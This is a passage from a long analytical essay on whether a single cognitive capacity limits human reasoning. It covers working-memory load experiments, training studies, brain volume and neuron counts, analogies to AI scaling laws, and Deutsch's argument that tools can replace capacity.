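Although capacity decides every result in the table, the correlation rises and then falls, because a problem separates people best when about half of them can solve it. The failure to find rising correlations is therefore no evidence against the capacity model, nor would finding them have supported it. A better test would be to change how much working memory people have available and measure the effect on their reasoning.

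### Occupying part of working memory

If reasoning depends on working memory, people should reason less well while doing a second task that occupies some of it.

Early experiments of this kind gave mixed results. In 1993, Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues asked people to draw conclusions from pairs of statements while saying the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. This made people slower and slightly less accurate, while repeating the numbers in normal order or pressing keys in a fixed pattern had no effect. In 2013, K. Venkata Rao and Baddeley had people solve matrix problems while counting backwards in twos from a three-digit number. The counting made them slower but did not clearly increase errors.

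The fullest test is Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues' *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023). Sixty students at Heidelberg University each worked on 18 problems from the Advanced Progressive Matrices, the harder Raven test, while a metronome ticked once a second. Chance decided which of four groups each student joined:

| Group | What they did on each beat | Part of working memory it was meant to occupy |
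|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Say a number from 0 to 9, in no order | Central executive |
| Counting | Count aloud from 1 to 4, over and over | Phonological loop |
| Key pressing | Press four keys in a clockwise pattern | Visuospatial sketchpad |
| Control | Nothing | None |

The random-number group solved significantly fewer problems than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Surprisingly, pressing keys in a spatial pattern did not lower scores, even though the test consisted entirely of shapes. None of the tasks changed how long people took on the problems they solved.

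The groups were assigned at random, and saying random numbers has no content in common with a matrix puzzle, so neither prior ability nor shared skills can easily explain the result. Occupying the executive part of working memory makes people worse at reasoning. Having to say random numbers explained 15% of the variance in scores, which Hagemann and colleagues contrast with the much larger share that correlational studies had suggested.

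That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the variance an experiment explains depends on its design as well as on the mind. The statistics imply that the random-number group scored about one standard deviation lower than the others, a large drop of roughly three problems out of 18. If half of the students had said random numbers, rather than a quarter, the same drop would have explained about 20% of the variance. A heavier load would presumably have explained even more.

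Hagemann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran a second experiment. Another 60 students did the same four things while taking three complex span tasks, and the secondary tasks explained 32%, 36% and 48% of the variance in span scores. If reasoning were only working memory, the secondary tasks should have lowered matrix scores just as much, so they concluded that other abilities must contribute to reasoning.

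This is a better argument, but some of the difference has other sources. Counting aloud and pressing keys also lowered scores on two of the three span tasks, so the larger figures partly reflect disrupted storage of sounds and positions, as well as disruption of the executive. When only the random-number group is compared with everyone else, the effect is 17% to 30% on the span tasks and 15% on the matrices, though this understates the effect on two of the span tasks because some of the comparison groups were also impaired. A matrix puzzle also stays on the screen, so a distracted person can look again, while the letters in a span task vanish after a few seconds. The matrix test was also less reliable, which makes any effect look smaller. The experiments establish that working memory is one cause of performance on reasoning tests, and they make it likely that there are others.

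Research on ageing also supports a causal role for working memory. In *Working memory mediation of adult age differences*, young adults who had to hold extra information in memory while reasoning showed a pattern of results like that of older adults with no extra load. Statistically controlling for differences in working memory also shrank the age gap in accuracy.

### One executive ability or several

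Because random numbers impaired performance, the next question is what the central executive contributes. Wang and colleagues used a star-counting task to separate its parts. The 215 students counted rows of stars from a given starting number, following plus or minus signs placed among the stars. The first level had only plus signs, so the students counted upwards throughout. At the second level, minus signs told them to count downwards, so they had to switch direction. At the third level, the signs swapped meanings, so they also had to suppress the habit of adding at a plus. Average accuracy fell from 89% at the first level to 80% at the second and 77% at the third.

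Scores at all three levels reflect a common ability, which includes keeping track of the running count. The second level should add switching, and the third should add suppressing a habit. The common ability predicted both working memory (0.32) and reasoning (0.46). Switching predicted working memory but not reasoning, and suppressing a habit predicted neither. The correlation between working memory and reasoning dropped from 0.52 to 0.18 once the model included all three, and Wang and colleagues calculated that executive processes explained 88% of what the two have in common.

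The 88% figure is probably too high. It compares squared correlations (1 − 0.18²/0.52²), and comparing the correlations themselves gives 65%. The model's own paths imply an even smaller share, because the part of a correlation that runs through a common cause is the product of its two effects, here 0.32 × 0.46, or about 0.15. The raw correlations between star counting and the reasoning tests are also weak, at 0.16 or less. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single task, and that the common ability may include alertness and ease with numbers.

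It seems fairly clear that the executive processes did not each explain a separate portion, although process overlap theory predicts that they would. The two reanalyses of attention and intelligence described earlier also failed to find separate portions. A single capacity would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to stay alert during dull tasks.

### Mental speed

Psychologists measure mental speed with tasks so easy that almost everyone gets them right, such as pressing a button as soon as a light comes on or choosing between two buttons. People with higher intelligence scores tend to respond faster, so reaction time correlates negatively with intelligence. Frischkorn (2019) cites a review of many such tasks in which the average correlation for a single task was −0.24. When researchers combine reaction times from several tasks, the correlation strengthens to between −0.40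 and −0.50.

Combining tasks raises the correlation for the same reason that adding up test scores gives a better estimate of *g*. As more similar tasks are combined, the correlation approaches the single-task figure divided by the square root of the average correlation among the tasks. If the tasks correlate with each other at 0.3, the limit is 0.24/√0.3, or 0.44. So the higher figures are about what we would expect if there is a general speed that single tasks measure badly.

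Even a correlation of 0.50 between mental speed and intelligence leaves three-quarters of the variance in intelligence unexplained. It is close to the 0.40 that Thorndike's group found between speed and the level of difficulty a student could reach. Part of the correlation may arise because many intelligence tests count how many problems a person solves before time runs out. The correlation alone also isn't enough to conclude that speed makes people reason better, because people who pay closer attention might both react faster and solve more problems.

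Speed could still matter by setting how much a person can hold in mind. Hagemann and colleagues discuss a theory by the psychologists Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos in which everything in working memory fades unless attention returns to it, and attention can refresh only one item at a time. Suppose an item fades after two seconds. Someone who needs 0.4 seconds to refresh an item can keep five items in mind, and someone who needs 0.5 seconds can keep four. If another task takes up half of each person's time, these limits fall to 2.5 and 2. On this theory, speed largely determines working memory capacity, so the two are not rival candidates for the limiting capacity.

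Under this theory, a gradual limit on speed could also turn into a threshold. On an easy problem, a slow or distracted person has little to hold in mind, so they take longer but still reach the answer. On a hard problem, the first pieces fade before the person has processed the last, and starting again doesn't help. Hagemann and colleagues use this to explain why backward counting made people slower in Rao and Baddeley's experiment, which used an easier matrix test, while random numbers made people fail more often on the harder one without slowing them down. The explanation came after the results, and the two experiments differed in other ways, so it needs to be tested by having the same people attempt easy and hard problems under the same load.

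### Training as a test

If one capacity limits every task, enlarging it should improve people's performance on tasks they have not practised. Working memory looked like the best capacity to try to enlarge, and in 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported success. Their participants practised a dual n-back task, which requires tracking two sequences at once, usually positions on a screen and spoken letters. The program made the task harder as people improved. Participants trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while others did no training. The trained groups then did better on digit span, and also on matrix tests that they had not practised. Those who had trained for longer gained more. Belonging to a trained group explained 7% of the variance in matrix performance. The trained groups did not improve on reading span, a complex span task.

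Later experiments with better controls did not find the gain in reasoning. Weng-Tink Chooi and Lee Thompson gave one group the dual n-back task and a second group a version that never got harder, so that both had reason to expect an improvement. After 20 days the first group had improved by 44% on the task itself, but did no better than the second on a complex span task or the Advanced Progressive Matrices. Thomas Redick and colleagues compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of searching for targets on a screen. The n-back group's scores fell slightly on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence.

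In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 studies of working memory training. Hagemann and colleagues summarise the gains over groups that did some other activity:

| What people were tested on | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Tasks the same as or very similar to the trained ones | about 0.8 |
| Other working memory tasks | about 0.3 |
| Verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension, arithmetic | less than 0.1 |

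A gain of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 IQ points. Wang and colleagues report that more recent meta-analyses also found no convincing evidence that training executive processes improves abilities very different from those trained.

This pattern could mean that training enlarged working memory but working memory isn't what limits reasoning. It could also mean that people just became skilled at the n-back task, without any increase in capacity.

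The middle row of the table tests whether capacity grew, because a larger capacity should raise scores on every working memory task. If the gain of 0.3 standard deviations in that row reflects a real increase in capacity, then with the same loading of 0.75 as before, capacity must have grown by 0.4 standard deviations. If that capacity also caused the 0.85 correlation with reasoning, scores on a reasoning test should have risen by 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.4, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The studies found less than half of that, which is hard to reconcile with the capacity model if the 0.3 gain is growth in capacity.

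The gain of 0.3 may come from learned strategies rather than greater capacity. Many working memory tasks reward the same strategies, such as grouping items or rehearsing them in a steady rhythm, and people may pick these up in training. Two experiments are consistent with this explanation. In the original experiment, the trained groups improved at repeating digits but not at reading span. In Chooi and Thompson's, participants improved by 44% at n-back but did not improve on another test of the same capacity. If n-back and complex span measure different abilities, as Burgoyne's factors suggest, training on n-back might not improve complex span.

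Time limits may explain why the first experiment found a benefit from training. Jaeggi and colleagues gave people only 10 or 11 minutes for 18 matrix problems, while Roberto Colom and colleagues used standard time limits and found no benefit. Scientific American links this difference to Chuderski's finding that a hurried matrix test is close to a test of working memory. On that account, trained people improved because the time limit made the reasoning test partly another memory test.

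The second reading preserves the idea of a single capacity but makes that capacity harder to measure. If someone can get 44% better at a working memory task while their capacity stays the same, their score reflects skill as well as capacity, so a high score alone doesn't show high capacity. On this reading, the training studies also weren't a fair test of whether capacity limits reasoning, because none of them clearly changed capacity.

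Hagemann and colleagues are not surprised that 10 or 12 hours of practice on one task did not change such a stable trait. Longer and more varied programmes have had mixed results. Florian Schmiedek and colleagues reported improvements in broad abilities after a hundred days of practice on many tasks, and Hagemann and colleagues call such results promising but preliminary. In other research, five weeks of practice on a range of working memory tasks produced no sizeable gains outside those tasks.

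## Brain size, neuron numbers and computing power

The word "compute" may be only a figure of speech for capacity. Taken literally, it implies that the brains of people with high IQs should have more of something that computes, such as tissue, neurons or connections, and that this difference should be large enough to account for the difference in what people can do.

### Brain volume

Brain volume is the easiest of these quantities to check because scanners can measure it in living people. The first scanning study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51 with IQ, but most later studies found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples, with more than 26,000 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.24. It also repeated the calculation with many other reasonable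 choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of them were 0.26 or lower. Tests with higher *g* loadings gave stronger correlations, as the capacity model would predict if a larger brain adds to a general capacity.

*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from one large British health study to avoid mixing different scanners and tests. Among 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had a brain scan and took at least one of four short tests, brain volume correlated with *g* at 0.276 after corrections for age and sex. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would therefore be predicted to have an IQ about 4 points above average (0.276 × 15). Some of the link is probably biological, because *Genome-wide meta-analysis of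 brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports genes that affect both traits.

The effect is small even if larger brains cause higher scores. When two people differ by 10 IQ points, brain size accounts for about 0.6 of a point at a correlation of 0.24 (0.24² × 10). Pietschnig and colleagues give 0.9 for this example, which would be right for a gap of 15 points.

Brain volume is also only a rough proxy for the features of the brain that affect intelligence. Cox and colleagues note that men's brains are about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's on average. At the rate above, that would predict a gap of nearly 6 IQ points, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate for the difference in size. Adding several overall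 measures of grey and white matter doesn't make brain scans much better at predicting IQ. Together, these measures accounted for 13.6% of the variance in *g* among Cox and colleagues' older participants and 5.4% among the middle-aged ones.

### Counting neurons

Neurons might be a better measure of computing power than volume, but researchers can count them only after death. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, dissolved cortex from 43 brains into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons, and counted them in samples of the liquid. The average cortex had 10.2 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 1.7 billion, or 17%. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, describe counts from 94 Danish brains, made by sampling tissue under a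 microscope, that ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion. The two methods disagree about the average by a factor of two, so the absolute numbers are uncertain, but both found that people differ considerably. In a thought experiment about human compute, tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range*, puts the standard deviation at 10% to 17%, depending on the source. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.)

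According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count*, nobody seems to have checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. Comparisons between species suggest that they might, since the number of neurons in the cortex predicts an animal's intelligence better than brain size does. Crows, for example, are very clever despite having tiny brains, which are full of tiny neurons. But the pattern may not hold within a species. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* bases the claim in its title on a study of 19 mice. In people, however, Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found that heavier lobes tended to contain more neurons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence on neurons and cognition within species equivocal, because guppies bred for larger brains perform better but mice with more neurons don't.

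It is also unclear why extra neurons would help anyone solve a matrix problem. Astral Codex Ten argues that the reason is probably not that they store more patterns, because someone who practises thousands of these puzzles still loses to a very able person who has seen far fewer. It suggests instead that a brain has more concepts to store than neurons, so each neuron serves several concepts. With more neurons, the concepts would overlap less, and a person could search for an answer more precisely before the problem faded from mind. This is speculation, but it would connect the number of neurons to the fading of working memory.

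### The size and speed of single neurons

Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, studied living neurons from patients with epilepsy or a brain tumour. Surgeons had removed healthy tissue from the temporal lobe to reach the diseased area beneath. The researchers traced the dendrites of 72 neurons from 25 patients. Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives signals, and their total length correlated with IQ at 0.51.

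Electrical pulses in neurons from patients with higher IQs also slowed less during rapid firing. The first pulse rose equally fast in patients with IQs above and below 100, but during rapid firing the speed of the rise fell to 74% of its initial value in the lower-IQ group and 84% in the higher-IQ group. In computer simulations using the neurons' traced shapes, the largest neurons could follow signals that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only about 200 changes a second.

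These are the most direct measurements of anything like computing power in human brain cells, but they come from few people and only two or three neurons per person. With 25 patients, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.75. The first scanning study of brain volume also found a correlation of 0.51, and studies with larger samples found half that.

More dendrite may not always go with higher intelligence. Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, used scans to estimate how densely dendrites fill the cortex. Cox and colleagues summarise this line of work as suggesting that sparser, better-organised dendrites may go with higher intelligence. This result and the single-cell result could both be true, because one comes from scans of living brains and the other from individual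 cells in the temporal lobe. Together they make it hard to argue that intelligence depends simply on the amount of wiring.

### Damage to particular regions

When people take fluid intelligence tests, brain scans show activity in particular parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. Alex Woolgar, John Duncan and their colleagues tested whether fluid intelligence depends on these regions by examining 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. Damage to each region predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not. The size of the loss depended on how much of these regions was damaged.

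A later study by the same researchers compared this network with the brain's language system. *Do we need language to think* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2018) reports that only damage to this network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and only damage to the language system predicted poor performance on a language task. Woolgar concluded that language is not at the core of sophisticated reasoning.

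Researchers disagree about which regions matter. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people took the harder Raven test. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially those with damage on the right, which doesn't fit Woolgar and Duncan's result for parietal damage.

The lesion studies come closest of all the brain evidence to showing a limited supply of something, because patients who lost more of one network lost more of their ability to solve new problems. They also complicate Jensen's comparison of *g* to a battery that powers separate motors, since that network seems to contribute much to solving unfamiliar problems and little to language. But losing tissue is different from never having had it, so the studies don't show that healthy people with high fluid intelligence have more tissue in these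 regions.

### Why similar brains differ so much

In 2022 a writer on machine learning pointed out a puzzle about size and ability. An AI model is a network of simulated neurons whose connections have adjustable strengths, called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running the network through a large body of data. The model's remaining error, called the loss, falls by a small fixed proportion each time developers multiply the parameters or the data by a given factor. Under these patterns, known as scaling laws, a slightly larger model is hardly any better. For example, if every tenfold increase in size cut the loss by 10%, a model 30% larger would cut it by only 1.2%.

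If brains follow similar laws, as comparisons between species suggest, people should be almost equally able, because nobody's brain is ten times the size of anyone else's. Yet people three standard deviations above the average do a great deal of the world's intellectual work, and people three below struggle with simple intellectual tasks. The writer considered four explanations for this gap.

First, a small fall in loss may bring many tasks within reach at once. This fits the capacity model, because a small difference in capacity matters a great deal if many tasks require similar amounts of it.

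The second explanation is that the differences between people are tiny and look large only because we pay attention to tasks on which people differ. IQ tests leave out tasks that everyone can do, such as recognising a chair, and tasks that nobody can do, such as factoring a 300-digit number in their head. The writer thought this was part of the answer, but that it couldn't explain why only some people can make technological advances.

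The third is that something other than size causes the differences, such as harmful mutations, which everyone carries in varying numbers. The AI researcher Katja Grace had already used this idea in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) to explain how similar brains can perform so differently. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but reach very different speeds because some are broken, and adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. The blog Slate Star Codex points out that most harmful mutations would make brains less efficient per unit of mass without making them smaller, so brain size would understate how much people differ.

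Mutations might do this by adding noise to each step of thought. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete twenty steps in a row 82% of the time, compared with 36% for someone who gets each step right 95% of the time. Noise would matter much less for recognising an object, which the brain does in one quick pass. Noise would also slow people's decisions, which fits the correlation between intelligence and reaction time.

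The fourth answer is that some people's brains have a better design, so they gain more from each extra neuron. The writer found this unlikely because brain scans would probably show such large differences. Also, IQ varies smoothly, while designs would differ in jumps. A reader suggested that brains share a design but differ in its settings, such as how quickly connections change with experience. The writer agreed that this was more plausible, since many genes could each adjust a setting slightly.

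### IQ as the logarithm of compute

A 2026 post on a rationality forum tried to convert IQ points into compute. The argument has four steps:

1. When developers give one set of problems to successive AI models, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. It typically takes about a year to climb from below 10% to above 90%.
2. Effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year. This is the amount of computation developers spend on training a model, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently they use it. The climb in step 1 therefore takes about a factor of ten in effective compute.
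3. On a typical IQ test question, people's chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points.
4. If the two climbs are equivalent, 50 IQ points correspond to a factor of ten in effective training compute.

The third step agrees with the 51 points calculated earlier for an item with a slope of 1.3. If the argument is right, IQ rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about 15 points, wherever a person starts. A person with an IQ of 145 would have about 63 times as much compute (1.8 factors of ten) as a person with an IQ of 55. The author found this gap surprisingly wide, called the rate a rough estimate, and allowed for 25 to 100 points per factor of ten.

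The fourth step is the weakest, because the two curves may be wide for unrelated reasons. One reader objected that developers choose test problems so that scores won't reach the top too quickly, and don't release tests that models already pass. The width of the AI curve would then depend partly on how people design tests. The width of the human curve depends on the question's *g* loading, and would be only 15 IQ points for the loading of 0.93 considered earlier. With such a question, the same argument would give 15 IQ points per factor of ten, even though people's brains were the same.

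The author also cites a more direct check, in which AI models' scores on an IQ-style test with unpublished questions rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The author treats this rate as a lower bound, because AI models find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which slows the rise in their total score. At that rate, someone with an IQ of 145 would need between about 180 and 1,000 times the compute of an average person.

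### The mismatch with real brains

The author admits that two people 50 IQ points apart can't plausibly differ tenfold in the raw compute of their synapses, because neither the size of human brains nor the energy they use varies nearly that much. Neuron counts show how large the mismatch is. If the standard deviation is 10%, someone three standard deviations above average has 1.3 times the usual number of neurons, which is 0.11 of a factor of ten (log₁₀ 1.3). If it is 17%, they have 1.51 times as many, or 0.18 of a factor of ten. An IQ of 145 is also three standard deviations above average, and the compute it needs depends on the exchange rate:

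| IQ points per factor of ten | Factors of ten needed for IQ 145 | Compute compared with IQ 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8 | 63 times |
| 50 | 0.9 | 8 times |
| 100 | 0.45 | 2.8 times |

Even the last row requires far more than 1.5 times. The comparison also favours the argument, because it assumes that the people with the highest IQs have the most neurons.

The gap is smaller if neurons are compared to a model's parameters, which is more natural. Developers usually increase parameters and data together, so ten times the training compute means only about 3.2 times the parameters. An IQ of 145 would then require 2.8 times the usual number of neurons at the middle rate and 1.7 times at the most generous one, which isn't far above 1.5. But people of the same age have had similar amounts of experience, whatever their brain size, so extra neurons should help a person less than extra parameters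 help a model that also gets more data.

The middle rate fits the observed effect of brain size surprisingly well. In Cox and colleagues' sample, one standard deviation of brain volume is about 9.5%, and it is associated with about 4 IQ points. If IQ rises with the logarithm of volume, this gives roughly 100 points per factor of ten in size, which is the same as 50 points per factor of ten in training compute. The agreement may be luck, since the calculation extrapolates from a difference of about 10% to a tenfold one. The rate may still be reasonable, but brain size varies too little to explain more than a small part of the differences between people.

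### What could fill the gap

Tickybob uses a thought experiment to show how much causes other than brain size would have to contribute to differences in intelligence. At the low end of the estimates, brain volume accounts for about 5% of the variance in intelligence. For neuron counts to account for all of it, they would have to vary 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, times as much as they do, with a standard deviation of 76% instead of 17%. The most able person among ten billion would then have about six times the average number of "effective neurons". A model with six times the parameters needs about 36 times the training compute.

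This calculation adds 76% of the average for each standard deviation, so it goes wrong for people below average. Someone with an IQ of 80 would have no effective neurons. If each standard deviation instead multiplies the number, it doubles every 15 IQ points under the same assumptions. A person with an IQ of 145 would have eight times the average, and a person with an IQ of 55 would have an eighth.

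One way to get this spread is for about 20 independent properties of the brain, each varying as much as neuron number does, to multiply together, since √20 is about 4.5. Several candidates for these properties have some support:

- **Efficiency.** One reader of the 2022 puzzle suggested that if neurons could reuse their synapses 10% faster, the benefit would be like having 10% more neurons. Goriounova and colleagues' faster pulses are the kind of difference this would require.
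- **Wiring.** Thorndike thought that a higher intellect had more connections. But someone with 1.5 times the usual number of neurons would need more than five times the usual number of connections on each one to reach an eightfold advantage, and nobody has found differences that large.
- **Learning.** An AI model has as many parameters before training as afterwards, though its abilities go from nothing to a great deal. People who learn more from the same experience, or who spend their spare moments turning shapes over in their minds, might differ in a similar way. Schooling raises test scores too.

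Another possibility, suggested in the 2026 post, is that IQ tests measure only the small part of the brain that does deliberate reasoning, and that this part varies more between people than the whole brain does. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' counts give this some support. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, averaged 3.0 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 24%. But three standard deviations above average, the equivalent of an IQ of 145, is only 1.7 times the average number. For an eightfold difference, a region that takes up a tenth of the average cortex would have to take up about four-fifths of it in someone with that IQ.

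It is also possible that 50 IQ points don't correspond to a factor of ten in anything, in which case there is no gap to explain. The conversion depends on the distances between IQs, which test scores alone can't determine. For the same reason, as a reader of tickybob's post pointed out, the bell curve of IQ scores can't show whether the brain's properties combine by adding or multiplying.

"Effective compute" could still be a single quantity that limits what a person can do, even if it is the product of many small advantages. But so far researchers have measured it only by the performance it is supposed to explain. To test the idea, they would need to measure several of these properties in the same people, such as neuron size, pulse speed and the condition of the connections between regions, and check whether multiplying the measurements predicts intelligence better than adding them.

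## Whether time, notes or other people can replace capacity

According to the capacity model, some tasks stay out of a person's reach however long they try. David Deutsch, the British physicist who founded quantum computing, disagrees. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that anyone can understand anything that has an explanation. He thinks people fail because they lack the right knowledge or enough motivation, and that tools can make up for any other shortfall.

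In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that a brain with enough time and memory could run any program, as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, can. Apart from the programs they run, he argues, brains can therefore differ only in speed and memory, and technology can increase both. People could use a machine that thinks faster than a brain to speed up their own thinking. Some people might lack a special piece of brain for mathematical insight, but he argues that this piece would only send signals to the rest of the brain, and a device could compute the same signals.

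The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond what human brains can understand, as quantum theory is for chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, they can use computers, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. If no tool could help, he argues, part of the world would have no explanation, and he regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural.

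Patel asked how this fits with the large differences between people, such as the fifth or more of American adults who scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. Deutsch answered that so many people can't all have faulty hardware, so the cause must be "software", meaning what they have learned and what they want. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. This argument is weak because biological differences don't have to be defects. Short people aren't faulty, for example, even though height varies across the population largely for genetic reasons.

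Deutsch allows for a hardware limit when a person is using up "the whole of our allocation of memory, speed, or whatever". But under the capacity model, this happens routinely. The disagreement is therefore about how often people reach their limits and how much tools help when they do.

### Finite memory and finite lives

The usual reply to Deutsch is that a universal Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, and no person does. Deutsch partly concedes this. He told Patel that they would both be dead in a hundred years, and that solving some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he also said that a real computer only approximates the universal machine, because it has limited memory and will eventually break down. He thinks these limits make no difference unless someone is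 running into them.

On some problems, people quickly reach the limits of what extra time and notes can do. Suppose someone with pencil and paper solves a knapsack problem by checking every possible selection of items, at one selection per second. Twenty items allow about a million selections, which take 12 days without sleep. Thirty items take 34 years. Each extra item doubles the work, so someone who works twice as fast or lives twice as long can manage only one more item. A better method would help far more than extra time, but the person would have to find it.

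Critics on rationality forums add that people can carry out a calculation without understanding it. A five-year-old could perhaps memorize the rules of logic and copy out a derivation in physics. But the child wouldn't know why one line followed another, and couldn't rebuild the derivation after losing a page. Notes preserve intermediate results, but a person still has to understand how to use them.

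Deutsch's remaining remedy is to add hardware to the brain. But if someone can't understand a theory until they get more memory, the capacity model correctly described them before the upgrade.

### A toy model in which long tasks have a threshold

A simple model from a rationality forum combines the two views. In this model, every mind would eventually finish every step, but minds below a certain level get stuck for so long that they can't finish long tasks in practice.

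A task is a chain of steps that a mind must do in order. For each step, the mind knows *Q* approaches, and *Q* represents its cognitive power. An approach takes at least one unit of time, and the chance that it takes longer than *t* is:

chance that one approach takes longer than *t* = *t*^−α

When α is small, some approaches take far longer than others. At α = 0.25, half of them take more than 16 units and a tenth take more than 10,000. The author chose a curve like this because most ideas for solving a problem either fail or are far slower than the best ones. A person may fill in one crossword clue in a second and spend an hour on the next.

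The mind always uses the fastest approach it knows. A step takes longer than *t* only if all *Q* approaches do, so if their times are independent:

chance that a step takes longer than *t* = (*t*^−α)^*Q* = *t*^−α*Q*

The mean time is the area under this curve. Nothing takes less than one unit, so the curve stays at 1 until *t* = 1, which gives an area of 1. The area beyond that point is 1/(α*Q* − 1) if α*Q* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. Adding the two areas gives:

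mean time per step = 1 + 1/(α*Q* − 1) = α*Q*/(α*Q* − 1)

With α = 0.25, the mean is finite only if the mind knows more than four approaches:

| Approaches known | Median time for one step | Mean time per step | Median time for the slowest of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | infinite | 21,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 | infinite | 760 |
| 4 | 2 | infinite | 145 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5 | 54 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2 | 12 |
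| 40 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

On a single step, a mind with two approaches typically takes little more than twice as long as a mind with five. Over a hundred steps, however, the weaker mind will probably meet at least one on which both of its approaches are extremely slow. If a unit of time is one minute, that step typically takes about 350 hours, while the slowest step for the mind with five approaches typically takes less than an hour. The weaker mind's time per step has an infinite mean, so its average keeps rising as the task gets longer, because longer tasks are likely to include even slower steps. Above the threshold, where the mean is finite, total time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and additional approaches soon save little.

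In the earlier calculation about chains of steps, a person could fail a step, and adding steps hardly sharpened the threshold. This case differs because a person cannot fail a step, though they may take a very long time to finish it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Every step is equally hard and independent of the others.** In reality, someone who misunderstands a problem will be slow at many of its steps.
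- **The approaches are unrelated.** Three variations on one idea will tend to fail together, so they should count as little more than one.
- **The mind knows which approach is fastest.** If it has to divide its time equally among all its approaches until one works, each step takes *Q* times as long. The threshold stays at four, but the best number of approaches is now eight, with a mean of 16 units. The mean is 25 units with five approaches and 44 with forty, so a mind with many ideas also needs good judgement about which to try.
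- **The times follow a power law.** The author thinks many other heavy-tailed distributions would give the same result, but some would not. If the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, very long times are still fairly common, but the mean is finite even for a mind with one approach, so there is no threshold.

The model also does not specify what determines *Q*. A person might know few approaches because they have little capacity or because nobody taught them more. If the cause is a lack of teaching, the threshold is a limit on knowledge, and Deutsch would have no reason to object to it.

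### Reasoning tests without a time limit

Removing the time limit from a reasoning test is a modest way to check whether slow thinkers can catch up. The results described earlier give two rough estimates of how much people's ranks would change without the limit.

Thorndike's group found a correlation of 0.40 between students' speed and their level (how hard a task they could do). If an untimed test measures level alone and a timed test gives speed and level equal weight, the two scores would correlate at (1 + 0.4)/√(2 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.84. If scores also follow a bell curve, the two tests would put a randomly chosen pair of people in the same order about 82% of the time.

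The other estimate comes from Adam Chuderski's study of time limits, in which working memory fully explained hurried reasoning but correlated at only about 0.62 with unhurried reasoning. If hurried reasoning is the same thing as working memory, it should also correlate with unhurried reasoning at about 0.62. Hurried and unhurried tests would then rank a pair of people in the same order about 71% of the time. Chuderski tested different people under each time limit, so this figure also assumes that the groups were alike.

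By either estimate, a time limit changes many people's ranks without reversing the overall order. Extra time should raise scores, since people reach problems they would otherwise never attempt, but it doesn't remove the differences between people. In the untimed experiment on dividing matrix problems into parts, adults with low fluid intelligence still did poorly until someone divided the problems for them.

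The toy model suggests why a longer time limit may help so little. A mind with eight approaches needs about three units of time for a 90% chance of finishing a step, while a mind with two approaches needs 100. For a 99% chance, they need 10 and 10,000. A weak solver given several times longer will still be stuck on many steps, and people usually give up long before they have spent 10,000 times the shortest time a step could take.

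### Notes and reminders

Deutsch's claim about pencil and paper is easier to test. If people differ mainly in how much they can hold in mind, and paper can hold it for them, writing things down should help people with low working memory capacity most. Psychologists call using external aids like this cognitive offloading.

In *Individual differences in working memory capacity predict benefits to memory* (2022), Ball, Peper and colleagues asked 268 students to drag labelled circles to the bottom of a screen in order. The students had to remember to take a few of the circles to other edges instead. On some trials they could set reminders by moving those circles near the correct edge in advance. They got about 57% of these circles right without reminders and about 95% with them. As this argument predicts, students with higher working memory capacity did better without reminders, but capacity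 made no significant difference when they could use them.

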